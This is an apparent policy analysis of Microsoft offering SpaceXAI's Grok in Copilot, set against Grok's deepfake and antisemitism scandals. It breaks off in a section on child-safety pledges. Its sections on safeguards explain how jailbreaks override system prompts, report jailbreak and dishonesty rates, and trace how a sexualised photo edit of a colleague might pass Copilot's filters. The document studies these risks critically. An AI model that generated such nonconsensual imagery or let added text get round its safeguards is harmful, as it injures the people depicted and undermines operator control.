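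### Whether offering a model endorses its maker

Microsoft does not appear to have explained why offering SpaceXAI's product should not count as approval of the company. But its strategy implies that a platform offering many suppliers' models does not endorse everything those suppliers do.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, hosts models that Microsoft does not necessarily endorse. Space Daily reported in 2025 that Azure AI Foundry made hundreds of models available to developers. O'Brien lists OpenAI, Meta, the French startup Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the companies behind them. These companies compete with one another and disagree about how to build AI, so Microsoft could not coherently endorse them all. Microsoft also agreed to host Grok while Musk was suing Microsoft, which hardly implied that it thought his lawsuit was justified.

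Excluding Grok would also have drawbacks. If Microsoft dropped every supplier whose conduct it disliked, one company would decide which AI developers could reach a great many offices. Customers who wanted Grok for ordinary reasons, such as its price, would lose it because of a scandal involving a different product.

This argument applies to Copilot only if Microsoft acts as a neutral platform there, and Copilot is much more selective than Azure. Its menu lists only three families of models, all picked by Microsoft. The February arrangement for Copilot Studio was closer to neutral because customers dealt with xAI directly. In September, Microsoft brought SpaceXAI under its own contract and vouched for Grok's data handling. Microsoft had also held back Grok 4 because of the model's output, so it already accepts some responsibility for its choice of models. It remains in dispute whether Microsoft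 should also take a supplier's conduct into account.

Microsoft could make the narrower claim that it vouches only for Grok's behaviour inside Copilot. Separating the model from the rest of SpaceXAI's conduct in this way is plausible if Copilot's safeguards work, but it is harder to defend when it comes to what SpaceXAI gains from the deal. Mullick points out that Grok gains a much wider audience at work, and Dataconomy made a similar point in 2025 about xAI's access to Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft would have to assume that this reach and respectability do nothing to sustain the conduct people object to, or that it bears no responsibility if they do.

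Customer choice also protects only customers. An administrator can keep Grok out of a company's documents, but no setting in Copilot would have helped Julie Yukari and the other women whose photos were altered on X. Anyone who defends the deal on grounds of neutrality has to believe that Microsoft's duties are to the people who buy and use Copilot, and that regulators and courts should deal with what a supplier does to everyone else.

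## The critics' case against the partnership

Only a few technology writers appear to have publicly criticised Microsoft's September decision, and most did so mildly. The organised campaigns over Grok in 2026 had other targets, mainly xAI, Apple, Google and the US government. A full case against Microsoft has to take many of its arguments from those campaigns.

### Who criticised the September decision

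Two days after the release, Anderson covered it for the online magazine MSFT Unboxed under a headline ending "the Fit Still Feels Off". His summary of the article is about Microsoft's assurance that Grok would drop its irreverent tone, though the headline could also refer to other concerns, such as the ethics of Grok's maker. On the Polish technology site Telepolis, Banasiak wrote in *Microsoft znowu miesza w pakiecie Office. Wielu się to nie spodoba* that Microsoft was meddling with Office again and that many people would not like it. His summary describes Microsoft diversifying its AI suppliers but does not explain why people would dislike the change.

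Christian Buckley, who writes buckleyPLANET, was much more specific in November, writing that Grok carries "more trust baggage than any other frontier model I can think of". He cited its antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the sexual deepfakes, and thought a balanced review had to discuss this record plainly. But he praised Grok's rapid improvement and low prices, and his post is closer to advice for IT departments than a protest against Microsoft.

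Other coverage was neutral. Punto Informatico, for example, reported the launch without mentioning the image scandal.

No victims' group, child-safety organisation or legislator appears to have publicly asked Microsoft to take Grok out of Copilot. No Microsoft employee or large customer appears to have objected publicly either. Some may have complained privately, and a customer that disapproved could leave Grok switched off without anyone outside noticing.

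The release was also easy to overlook because it was a preview in three applications, it was unavailable in Europe, and Microsoft had not advertised any image generation. This might explain why campaigners who spent January trying to stop Grok from making pictures did not react, but none has given a reason.

Some people with strong grounds for objecting to Grok have pursued its maker, xAI, rather than Microsoft. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, is suing xAI. She alleges that Grok generated sexualised images and an abusive video of her without her consent. She wants the company to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more.

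A separate controversy about Copilot and sexual images began in the same month and is easy to confuse with this one. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*, reported that contractors who grade Copilot's accuracy routinely had to assess sexually explicit material, including upskirt photos, without warning. Their complaint is about what people send to Copilot and how reviewers have to deal with it, so it isn't evidence about Grok.

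### Earlier objections to the Azure deal

Microsoft's first Grok deal drew sharper criticism than the Copilot release did. In May 2025, when Microsoft added Grok 3 to Azure AI Foundry, the technology site Gizmodo published *Microsoft’s Partnership With Elon Musk’s Grok AI Isn’t a Feature—It’s a Liability*. The article appeared more than seven months before the image scandal and concerned earlier incidents. Days before the deal, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and had called itself "skeptical" about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

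Gizmodo's main worry was that someone might have caused Grok's behavior on purpose. Grok began fixating on the killing of white farmers in South Africa a day after it largely debunked a post by Musk on the subject. xAI blamed a "programming error" for the Holocaust remarks. Gizmodo doubted that explanation and argued that if Musk was influencing Grok's answers at all, Grok should be considered much less credible. It did not expect immediate trouble for Microsoft, because the partnership was still small.

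The Tom's Guide article *Microsoft and xAI's Grok partner up* also mentioned the Holocaust remarks, but gave more space to Musk's feud with OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner. It described Grok as bound to join Azure's catalogue at some point, given how many other models were already there.

Gizmodo's objection arguably applies better to Word than to Azure. A developer who picks a model from a catalogue can test it first, while an office worker who asks for a summary of a policy debate may not notice a slant in the answer. A filter for sexual content wouldn't catch that slant either.

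The closest thing to dissent inside Microsoft also dates from 2025. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* reports that Grok's pro-Hitler posts that July "set off alarm bells inside Microsoft". Microsoft held back Grok 4 in response. No similar account of the September 2026 decision has emerged.

### What campaigners asked of Apple and Google

Apple and Google came under much more pressure than Microsoft, because their app stores distributed the apps people used to make the images. On 9 January 2026, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey asked both companies to remove X and Grok until X had dealt with its policy violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026).

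Five days later, 28 advocacy groups made the same demand without the time limit. They explained their reasons in a letter to Google's chief executive (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations*, 2026) and sent another to Apple. UltraViolet, an American women's organisation, led the effort as part of the "Get Grok Gone" campaign.

Both apps stayed in Apple's store, but the pressure may have had some effect. Apple told the three senators in a letter obtained by NBC News that it had privately threatened to remove Grok in January. According to Apple's account, quoted in iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, the company contacted the teams behind both apps and reviewed the updates they submitted. It found that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that the Grok app had not, so it rejected Grok's update and warned that the app could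 be removed. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that xAI made further changes and Apple approved its second submission.

Apple had a reason to present itself as firm, because it was writing to politicians who had publicly demanded action. Still, its claim that it rejected an update is specific enough that xAI could have contradicted it. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* (2026) expressed regret that Apple had not carried out its threat. Google's response is less clear, because neither company nor the senators had published a reply when iDrop News wrote about Apple's letter.

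In June, after Apple's approval, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. Hosting an old image is a different failure from generating a new one, but both can harm the person pictured.

### The campaign against government use

Campaigners also objected to the US government's use of Grok. This case is closer to Copilot's because federal agencies were adopting Grok for their own work.

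More than two dozen groups urged the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, to bar Grok from government, according to FedScoop's *Grok for government*. The General Services Administration, which buys products and services for other agencies, made a deal for Grok anyway. An official said the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines.

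After the image scandal, Public Citizen, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent a letter demanding that federal agencies suspend Grok immediately. It was their third since August 2025, according to The Biggish's *Nonprofits demand federal Grok ban after thousands of nonconsensual deepfakes generated*. By then the Pentagon was deploying Grok under a $200 million contract, according to Gadget Review's *35 State Coalition Demand App & Play Store Delete X*. No agency appears to have suspended Grok in response.

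UltraViolet had also campaigned against the Defense Department's adoption of Grok, so at least some of these groups object to institutions using Grok even when the institution has nothing to do with making sexual images. They could have objected to Copilot on the same grounds. Their silence about Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that they approve of the deal.

### Whether the deal rewards SpaceXAI

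The most direct moral objection is that Microsoft gave new business to a company that had let abuse continue. None of the September critics seems to have made this argument in full, so this is a reconstruction from what campaigners said about others. The argument has three premises: Grok's maker knew about the abuse and failed to stop it, a place in Copilot benefits the company, and a company that keeps winning customers after a scandal has less reason to change.

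The first premise is well supported, because journalists and consumer groups had publicly warned of the problem months before the surge. The three senators wrote in a letter, quoted by CyberScoop, that there could be "no mistake about X's knowledge, and, at best, negligent response".

The partnership plausibly benefits SpaceXAI, but nobody outside the two companies can measure how much. Because so few customers can use the preview, respectability may be worth more to SpaceXAI at this stage than the money.

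Apple's experience supports the third premise. Apple said the Grok team made further changes once the app's place in the App Store was at risk. This suggests that Grok's developer responds when a business partner makes access depend on the developer's conduct.

A defender of Microsoft can use the same example to argue that this kind of pressure works only if the supplier gains something by improving. The senators asked for removal only until X fixed the violations. State AG Report noted that even the attorneys general who pressed xAI in January acknowledged its recent steps. If SpaceXAI had dealt with the problem by September, Microsoft was rewarding the improvement.

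This defence would be stronger if Microsoft had publicly made Grok's place in Copilot depend on SpaceXAI's conduct elsewhere. Microsoft may have made demands in private, as Apple did for months. Without evidence of that, critics can fairly object that Microsoft gave up leverage.

### Whether SpaceXAI's record predicts its conduct

Buckley's phrase "trust baggage" implies that customers should consider a supplier's history when they choose a model. His two examples, the antisemitic posts and the sexual images, involved different functions of Grok, and Gizmodo's "white genocide" example adds a third incident. A single technical fault is unlikely to explain all three, so a critic could expect Grok's developer to keep releasing products without enough care and fixing them only after a public outcry. Buckley gives the first two examples, but the prediction is this report's inference.

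One reply is that these incidents happened on X, where Grok's irreverence was part of its appeal. SpaceXAI has different incentives when it sells to businesses, which would leave if Grok embarrassed them. The General Services Administration's finding on Grok 4 also suggests that the text model can pass an institution's checks. That finding is only modest support, because outsiders can learn little from it about later versions and nothing about how the company would handle a new failure.

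SpaceXAI's past conduct is a better guide to what it still controls than to what Microsoft controls. SpaceXAI trains the model, decides when to release new versions and is likely to know first if something goes wrong. Microsoft chooses the system prompt and filters and can remove Grok from the menu. Critics therefore have good reason to expect trouble from new versions in particular, which come out frequently. Buckley jokes that Grok's release schedule would alarm most companies' change advisory boards, the committees that approve software changes.

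This is a strong case for testing each version before it reaches customers and watching it closely afterwards, but a weaker one for refusing to deal with SpaceXAI. To justify refusing, critics would need to show that Microsoft's checks are likely to miss the failures that SpaceXAI's record suggests.

### Whether distributors share responsibility

The 28 groups argued that Google, as a distributor, had rules against this material, that the apps broke them, and that Google could remove the apps but was instead "profiting". They listed five Google Play policies, including those on child endangerment, AI-generated content and illegal activities. In the press release, UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026), Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center concluded, "Where Grok has failed to act, Apple and Google must."

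Neither document names Microsoft, so applying the argument to Copilot is again a reconstruction. Parts of it apply well, since Microsoft has its own rules for AI, sells Copilot and can remove Grok at any time. But there is no evidence that Grok in Copilot has produced the kind of images that made it a violation for the stores to carry the apps.

The causal link is also much weaker, because removing Grok from Word would not have stopped anyone from making these images on X. The groups cited Genevieve Oh's finding that Grok's account posted about 85 times as many sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images as the five other leading sites for this material combined, which averaged 79 new "undressing" images an hour. The two categories may not match exactly, but the gap is so large that making X and Grok harder to get could plausibly have reduced the abuse.

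Microsoft is therefore much less responsible for the images than the app stores were, if responsibility depends on helping people make them. A critic can still argue that Microsoft is wrong to support SpaceXAI financially, but that is the objection about rewards, and it needs evidence about what SpaceXAI gains and whether the company has changed. Microsoft's defenders would add that a platform does not endorse every supplier.

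### The burden on administrators and staff

Buckley wrote that choosing between Grok and Claude in Copilot is now "an admin decision, and it lands on IT". He presents this as a fact about the new menu. He does not say that Microsoft has passed a difficult ethical choice to its customers, though that complaint is a small inference from what he wrote.

Administrators are used to judging whether a product is secure, but they are less likely to have the authority to decide whether their employer should do business with SpaceXAI after the scandal. They also know less than Microsoft about the model and its test results. Other employees have even less say. Once an administrator enables Grok, an employee who objects to it can manually choose GPT or Claude but cannot remove Grok from the organisation's Copilot.

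In practice the burden is light as long as Grok stays off by default, as Shintaku describes. Microsoft could spare customers the decision only by making it for them, and some would resent that. The complaint would become much more serious if Microsoft turned Grok on by default, because administrators would then have to act to keep it out, possibly without knowing much more about it than they do now.

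### Legal and reputational risk for customers

Gizmodo's headline called the 2025 partnership a "liability" for Microsoft, and its subheading warned that Grok was not a model to be associated with at that moment. A critic could extend the warning to Microsoft's customers, who might share Grok's legal trouble and bad reputation if they use it at work.

The legal trouble is still growing. In November 2026, two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Asato's case will test how British privacy law applies to AI systems. But these lawsuits are against the companies behind Grok, and nothing in either case suggests that a business that used Grok to tidy a spreadsheet would be liable for images it did not make.

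Disruption is a more realistic legal risk. A court or regulator could restrict Grok, or SpaceXAI could withdraw a model to settle a case. Customers whose work depended on it would have to switch, though this would be easier because Copilot offers GPT and Claude in the same menu. Asato's case poses little risk to British customers for now, since Microsoft does not offer them Grok in Copilot.

The reputational risk depends heavily on the customer. A children's charity or a school would find it harder than an engineering firm to explain why it had enabled a model from SpaceXAI, even if staff used it only for budgets. The risk falls mainly on organisations that choose to use Grok, and none appears to have reported losing donors, clients or employees over it.

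## Whether Copilot's controls prevent the same harm

Grok in Copilot almost certainly can't make the kind of picture that caused the scandal, because the Grok models Microsoft is known to offer produce only text. But Copilot has its own image tool, and people have asked it for sexual edits of photos. Whether an employee could use Copilot to undress a colleague in a photo therefore depends mostly on Microsoft's safeguards, whichever model the employee picked.

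### The path of a request

Microsoft has published general descriptions of how Copilot handles a request, but most of them predate Grok's arrival in Office. Applied to Grok, they suggest this sequence:

1. An employee opens Copilot in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, selects Grok and types a request.
2. Copilot adds relevant work data. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a template for public bodies assessing privacy risks, describes Copilot as working within the customer's own part of Microsoft's cloud and using only what the employee has permission to view.
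3. Copilot adds Microsoft's system prompt. Windows Central reports that this applies to Grok, but Microsoft does not appear to have published the text.
4. Grok writes a reply. Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed which version it uses or where the model runs.
5. Microsoft's filters check the exchange. Windows Central mentions "enterprise guardrails" without listing them, and it is unclear which filters cover Grok in Office.
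6. Microsoft stores data about the exchange. Microsoft describes this for Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Excel, in documentation older than the Grok option.
7. Copilot shows the reply or changes the open document.

Where Grok runs may determine whose filters apply. Microsoft runs Grok 4.3 on its own cloud for developers, while xAI hosted the Grok model in Copilot Studio outside Microsoft's systems. SpaceXAI is a subprocessor, so Grok falls under Microsoft's contract, but this does not establish whose servers it runs on.

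If SpaceXAI hosts the Office version, the company's filters might provide a second check. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a technical description of the model, says that only "some deployment surfaces" get additional filters for severe harms such as child sexual abuse material. It does not say whether Copilot is one of those surfaces.

The permission rule in the second step protects confidential files but does little for people in photos. Anyone who can open the team's picture folder can presumably give Copilot a picture from it, even though the people pictured agreed, at most, to let colleagues see the photos.

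### Whether Grok can make or edit images

Microsoft has not named the version of Grok in Office, but the likely candidates all produce only text. Microsoft lists Grok 4, 4.1 Fast, 4.20 and 4.3 on Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry) as accepting text and images and producing text. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6, the version Punto Informatico thought most likely, the same way. Microsoft had also offered Grok in Copilot Studio as a text-only model.

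This is strong indirect evidence that Grok can't generate images in Office either. That conclusion would be wrong only if Office used an unannounced model or a later one with new abilities.

Grok may still be able to view photos. GitHub (2026) announced that Grok 4.5 accepts images in GitHub Copilot, so Microsoft already sends images to a Grok model in one product. It is unclear whether Copilot in PowerPoint does the same.

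A text model can also help make pictures by writing a description and passing it to a separate image generator, as many chatbots do. SpaceXAI's own PowerPoint add-in probably works this way. It can generate images, but its default model in August was Grok 4.6, which outputs only text, so another component must draw them, most likely Grok Imagine.

The image generator matters more here than the language model. Microsoft has not announced that it is adding Grok Imagine to Copilot, so image requests would presumably go to Copilot's usual image tool. No public documentation seems to confirm this for users who have selected Grok.

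The Grok text model in Copilot may also differ from the one on X. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August, it had not yet added the model to X or its consumer apps. If Microsoft chose that version, Copilot and X users may have been using different models in September.

### Asking for a sexualised edit of a colleague

Suppose an employee selects Grok in PowerPoint, points to a colleague's photo on a slide and asks for a version showing her in a bikini. Reuters counted requests like this on X in January.

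Copilot would receive the employee's request first, because it runs the chat pane. The rest of the route is inferred. Copilot might send the words, and perhaps the photo, to Grok, which could either refuse or ask the image tool for an edit. Copilot might also identify the message as an image request and send it directly to the image tool, bypassing Grok. Grok could write code to crop or recolour the photo, but it could not generate a realistic body.

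Several safeguards should stop the edit. Microsoft's system prompt could instruct Grok to refuse, and filters could block the request or the finished picture. Grok's own training seems less likely to stop it. SpaceXAI says it trains the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes, but a bikini edit may look too mild to count. On X in May 2025, Grok rejected requests for full nudity but put women in bikinis.

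The image tool's own safeguards matter most because that tool would have to produce the picture. Nobody appears to have published a test of requesting a nonconsensual sexual image with Grok selected in Office, so it is not known whether Copilot would refuse.

Microsoft would probably keep a record of the request and the reply. The employee would be using a licensed account, so an employer could probably trace the request to them. This might deter some people who would make such requests from an anonymous account on X. But a record helps the colleague only if someone looks at it. Julie Yukari found out what strangers were doing because X notified her, and there is no obvious reason Copilot would notify the woman in the photo.

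If Copilot did make the picture, it would stay in the presentation until the employee shared it, whereas Grok's account on X posted such pictures under the victims' own posts. Copilot therefore lacks the mechanism that spread the abuse so widely, although sending one picture to an office group chat could still seriously harm the woman in it.

The employee could also ask for a sexual story about her. The lack of image output would not prevent this, because Grok could write the story itself. Microsoft's published findings about Grok are most relevant to this type of request.

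### Microsoft's safety findings on Grok

Microsoft has repeatedly found Grok's text models less safe than other models it offers, and it publishes these findings for developers in Foundry's model descriptions. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) calls the model "less aligned" than others the company had evaluated. Grok 4 had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft also warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

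Microsoft repeated that warning in *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*. For three other versions, described in *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, it changed the wording to "less safe" and included sexual content among the higher risks. It also reported that jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often on these versions than on other models.

These findings are credible because Microsoft had a commercial reason to rate a product it was selling favorably. The written findings don't include rates, the number of prompts or the names of the competing models, and they refer readers to a separate benchmark tab and chart for the scores. They show that Grok did worse than its rivals on Microsoft's tests, but not how often an office worker would get explicit text. They also provide no evidence about image generation, because these models don't generate images.

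In February 2026, the month of the Copilot Studio release, Microsoft told developers in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) that evaluations of Grok 4.1 Fast indicated an increased risk of explicit or harmful content. The Copilot Studio announcement mentioned Microsoft's evaluations but not this warning. A model can evidently go through Microsoft's evaluations, do worse than its competitors and still reach customers.

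Microsoft's launch announcement for Grok 4.6, reposted as *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, gives results for coding and office work but none for safety. SpaceXAI has published its own safety results for that version, which show how often the model complied with requests it should have refused.

| SpaceXAI's test | What it contains | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General refusals | Harmful requests in six languages, some with hidden intent | 1.10% | 0.93% |
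| Child safety | Conversations in the most severe category of child-safety requests | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard jailbreaks | Known attacks and others SpaceXAI found itself | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | A published set of jailbreak tests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | Attacks spread over a longer conversation | Not reported | 1.0% |

The results are mostly good, although Grok 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on StrongREJECT and complied with about one attack in 26. SpaceXAI does not report how many prompts most of these tests used, which makes the 0.00% for child safety hard to interpret. A model would score zero whether it refused all of 50 requests or all of 50,000. SpaceXAI also has no separate category for sexual content about real adults, the category most relevant to misuse against an office colleague.

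SpaceXAI's low rates don't necessarily contradict Microsoft's findings. Microsoft compared earlier versions of Grok with other companies' models, and a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can still rank last. Grok 4.6 may also have improved on Grok 4.3. But SpaceXAI ran the refusal and jailbreak tests itself, with safeguards that may differ from Copilot's. An independent test of Grok inside Word would be more informative than either company's results.

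### What a system prompt and filters can correct

A system prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour without retraining. Microsoft can use one to make Grok formal, keep it to office tasks and tell it to refuse sexual requests. Grok will therefore plausibly be less irreverent in Copilot than on X, as Windows Central expects.

But a system prompt is only more text for the model to read. It works because the developer trained the model to follow such instructions, so Microsoft depends on SpaceXAI's training even when it writes the prompt itself. A jailbreak is added text that leads the model to follow the user instead. The system prompt also does not remove anything the model learned in training, including how to write sexual material.

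Some evidence suggests that prompts help. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) reports that safeguards such as system prompts reduced the success of attacks on that model to nearly zero. It also lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 for the model on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so resisting attacks did not mean that the model behaved well in other ways. Given Microsoft's later findings on jailbreaks, the near-zero result may not hold for newer versions.

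Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. They can catch an explicit reply even after a jailbreak has worked. When Microsoft added Grok 4 to its developer platform, it turned on its filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, by default. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it also added a safety prompt that developers cannot disable.

Microsoft requires developers using Grok 4.3 to use both safety instructions and the filtering service, but warns that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks", partly because Grok may produce types of harm that the filters do not cover. It also tells developers to test the model for their own purposes before releasing anything built on it.

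Microsoft is the developer of Copilot, and its customers receive a finished product and don't write the system prompt. The testing Microsoft recommends to others therefore falls mainly to Microsoft itself. It may well have tested Grok in Office thoroughly, but it does not appear to have published any results.

Another weakness of image filters is that they can detect nudity, and perhaps a bikini, but not whether the woman in the photo agreed to the edit. The safest rule would be to refuse every sexualised edit of a photo that seems to show a real person. This would block some harmless requests, such as a swimwear company's edits to its own catalogue, and Microsoft has to decide whether that is acceptable.

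### Sexual requests to Copilot's own image tool

On 28 September 2026, sixteen days after Grok's release in Copilot, the technology news outlet 404 Media published *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts — And They're Horrified*, the investigation that reported the contractors' complaints about explicit images. It raised doubts about Microsoft's own image safeguards. The investigation drew on internal documents from contractors who rate Copilot's image edits, including instruction guides, real users' prompts and pictures, and conversations from the contractors' message board. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Users' Prompts and Uploaded Images Are Reviewed by Human Contractors* (2026) summarises the investigation in detail.

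At least hundreds of contractors compare image edits generated by Copilot. They see the user's request, the uploaded picture and two edits, and then choose the better edit. One contractor told 404 Media that many of the prompts were "sexual in nature and dubiously consensual", and that faces were never obscured.

Contractors described requests to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts. One reported a prompt that seemed meant to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls. Another came across a set of eight upskirt photos and asked superiors to add a way to flag unsafe content.

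404 Media did not identify Grok as the tool involved, so its findings concern Microsoft's image tool.

The investigation shows that people bring the same kind of request to Copilot that they brought to Grok on X. Copilot probably complied sometimes, because contractors were choosing between finished edits, and one asked who had decided that Copilot should be "basically generating porn". Some of those edits could still have left out the sexual part of the request. The documents do not show how often Copilot refused, since refused requests might never have reached the contractors. The word "many" came from one contractor and can't be turned into a rate.

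The rating method is itself troubling. Contractors judged whether an edit followed the instructions, preserved the rest of the picture, avoided visible flaws and looked good overall. 404 Media reported that they were not hired to flag offensive content. A sexual edit that followed the instructions could therefore score higher than a cautious one, which matters if Microsoft uses the ratings to improve the tool. Microsoft may remove harmful examples at another stage, but it did not describe such a stage in its reply to 404 Media. A spokesperson said the company uses customer data as its terms allow, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct.

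It is also unclear whether these requests came from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version for organisations, because Bot Mutiny refers to the Copilot chatbot and Microsoft offers several products under that name. Microsoft 365 Copilot has stricter data terms, and people may behave differently on an employer's account. But if it shares an image tool with the chatbot, the same weaknesses could appear in PowerPoint, whether or not the employer had turned on Grok.

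### Which objections the controls answer

Grok probably can't produce images in Copilot, which is the main reason Copilot's design largely addresses the fear that Microsoft has put X's undressing tool into Office. That inability is a more reliable limit than any instruction against producing images. Microsoft could remove the limit by connecting Grok Imagine or choosing a version of Grok that can produce images. Customers would then need a new assessment, because nearly all the published safety results concern text.

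The controls do less to address concerns about explicit or abusive writing. Microsoft's own tests give critics good reason to ask for results from Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Leaving Grok off avoids this risk but does not improve Copilot's image tool.

Other objections, such as the one about rewarding SpaceXAI, have nothing to do with what Grok produces in Office.

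## Whether the deal fits Microsoft's own responsible-AI promises

Microsoft does not appear to have broken any of its published rules by adding Grok to Copilot. Those rules mostly cover what Microsoft's own products do and how customers use them, and largely leave out what suppliers do elsewhere. Critics have a better case that the deal works against the purpose of some of Microsoft's commitments, especially those on sexual imagery.

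### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's teams follow an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, when they build and release AI. The company recently rewrote it and described the new version in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the changes on 2 September, ten days before Grok became available in Word.

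The Standard now has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds. The new Deployer Chapter covers finished AI applications from other companies that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public through its websites and products. Grok in Copilot doesn't fit neatly into either chapter, because it is another company's model inside Microsoft's application.

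The Developer Chapter almost certainly still applies. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among its applications and notes that applications can combine its own models with third-party ones. In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft also tells customers that the Standard guides how teams design, build and test AI applications. So before releasing Copilot with Grok in it, Microsoft should have identified, measured and reduced the risks, then reviewed the result. But those duties cover the product that customers receive, which does not include SpaceXAI's image generator on X.

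The Deployer Chapter comes closer to examining a supplier. Teams following it read the original developer's documentation, consider foreseeable misuse and, where they can, work with the developer on incidents. It would presumably apply if Microsoft put the Grok chatbot itself on a Microsoft website. Even then, the team would assess that chatbot and how people might use it, with no stated duty to consider the developer's other products.

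A release needs a further check, called a Sensitive Use review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, alongside nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

A critic could argue that Grok in Copilot should have qualified for a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft had found several Grok models more likely than others to produce sexual content, and an employee could use such a model to write degrading material about a colleague, which could cause psychological harm. Microsoft could answer that Copilot already used GPT and Claude to write text, so adding Grok did not create a new kind of use. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it conducted a Sensitive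 Use review of Grok.

Microsoft has described such a review for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. Cowork qualified because it acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft's specialists tested it for risks including jailbreaks and harmful content, and the company released it through the Frontier program in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Grok also started in Frontier, but the transparency report includes no release case study about it, and the report's review figures end in June, more than two months before Grok reached Office.

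The Standard therefore covers other companies' models once they are inside a Microsoft product, but apparently not what the supplier does outside that product. Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risk, similarly sorts technologies and uses into risk categories. Neither its definition of a sensitive use nor that of an unsupported one depends on who made the model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post introducing the transparency report, links trust to confidence that AI systems operate reliably and securely. A supplier could meet that test in Word while its image tool was harming people on X.

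### What Microsoft requires of its own image generators

The transparency report also describes how Microsoft tested its own image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. The developers treated nudity and child safety as key risks from the start. They filtered harmful pictures out of the training data, then tested MAI-Image-1 without safeguards to learn what it could produce. After adding filters for requests and finished images, they attacked the system again.

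The developers' tests showed that the first model might add children to a picture when nobody had requested any, for instance when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. To protect children, they made the filter more sensitive, knowing that it would block some harmless pictures. For the second model, Microsoft reports that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children in its tests.

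These are Microsoft's own results, and both models generate pictures from text, so the results provide little evidence about edits to photos of real people. 404 Media's investigation into Copilot's image edits is a reason not to assume that every Microsoft image tool meets the same standard. Still, it is hard to see how the version of Grok that X offered at the turn of the year could have passed such a process, given how simple the requests were.

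Microsoft did not offer that image tool, so the comparison does not show a breach. But critics can fairly point out that Microsoft considers this type of harm serious enough to justify blocking innocent pictures in its own products, yet has not published any minimum standard that a supplier's image products must meet.

### The human rights commitment

Microsoft's Global Human Rights Statement may cover more of a supplier's conduct than its other commitments do. Microsoft calls the statement foundational to its AI principles and says it draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard on companies' responsibilities to the people their business affects.

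Under Principle 13 of that standard, a company should address the harm it causes and also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. Microsoft has a business relationship with SpaceXAI, and sexual images of people who never consented affect their rights to privacy and dignity.

It is hard to establish whether Microsoft is directly linked to the harm, because a contract with a company does not link a customer to everything that company does. If a factory abuses workers while they sew a retailer's shirts, the retailer's product is linked to the abuse. The link is much weaker if the abuse happens at another of the supplier's sites, which makes something the retailer doesn't buy. Microsoft could say that it buys a text model and that the harm came from an image tool on X. A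 critic could reply that one company makes both under one brand, and that Microsoft's money and reputation support the whole business.

Microsoft's reading fits the wording better, at least as long as Copilot uses only Grok's text models. The critic's reply is closer to the principle's purpose, which is to stop companies from ignoring harm because a partner caused it. Even a clear link to the harm would not automatically oblige Microsoft to end the deal, because the Guiding Principles expect a company to use its influence first and consider leaving if that fails. Apple says it used its influence over Grok in roughly this way, but Microsoft has not said whether it did.

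### Pledges on child safety and intimate imagery

In April 2024 Microsoft joined other AI companies in adopting child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and the group All Tech Is Human. Signatories agreed to assess their own models for the ability to generate child sexual abuse material before hosting them. They also agreed to minimise their hosting of third-party models that generate it.

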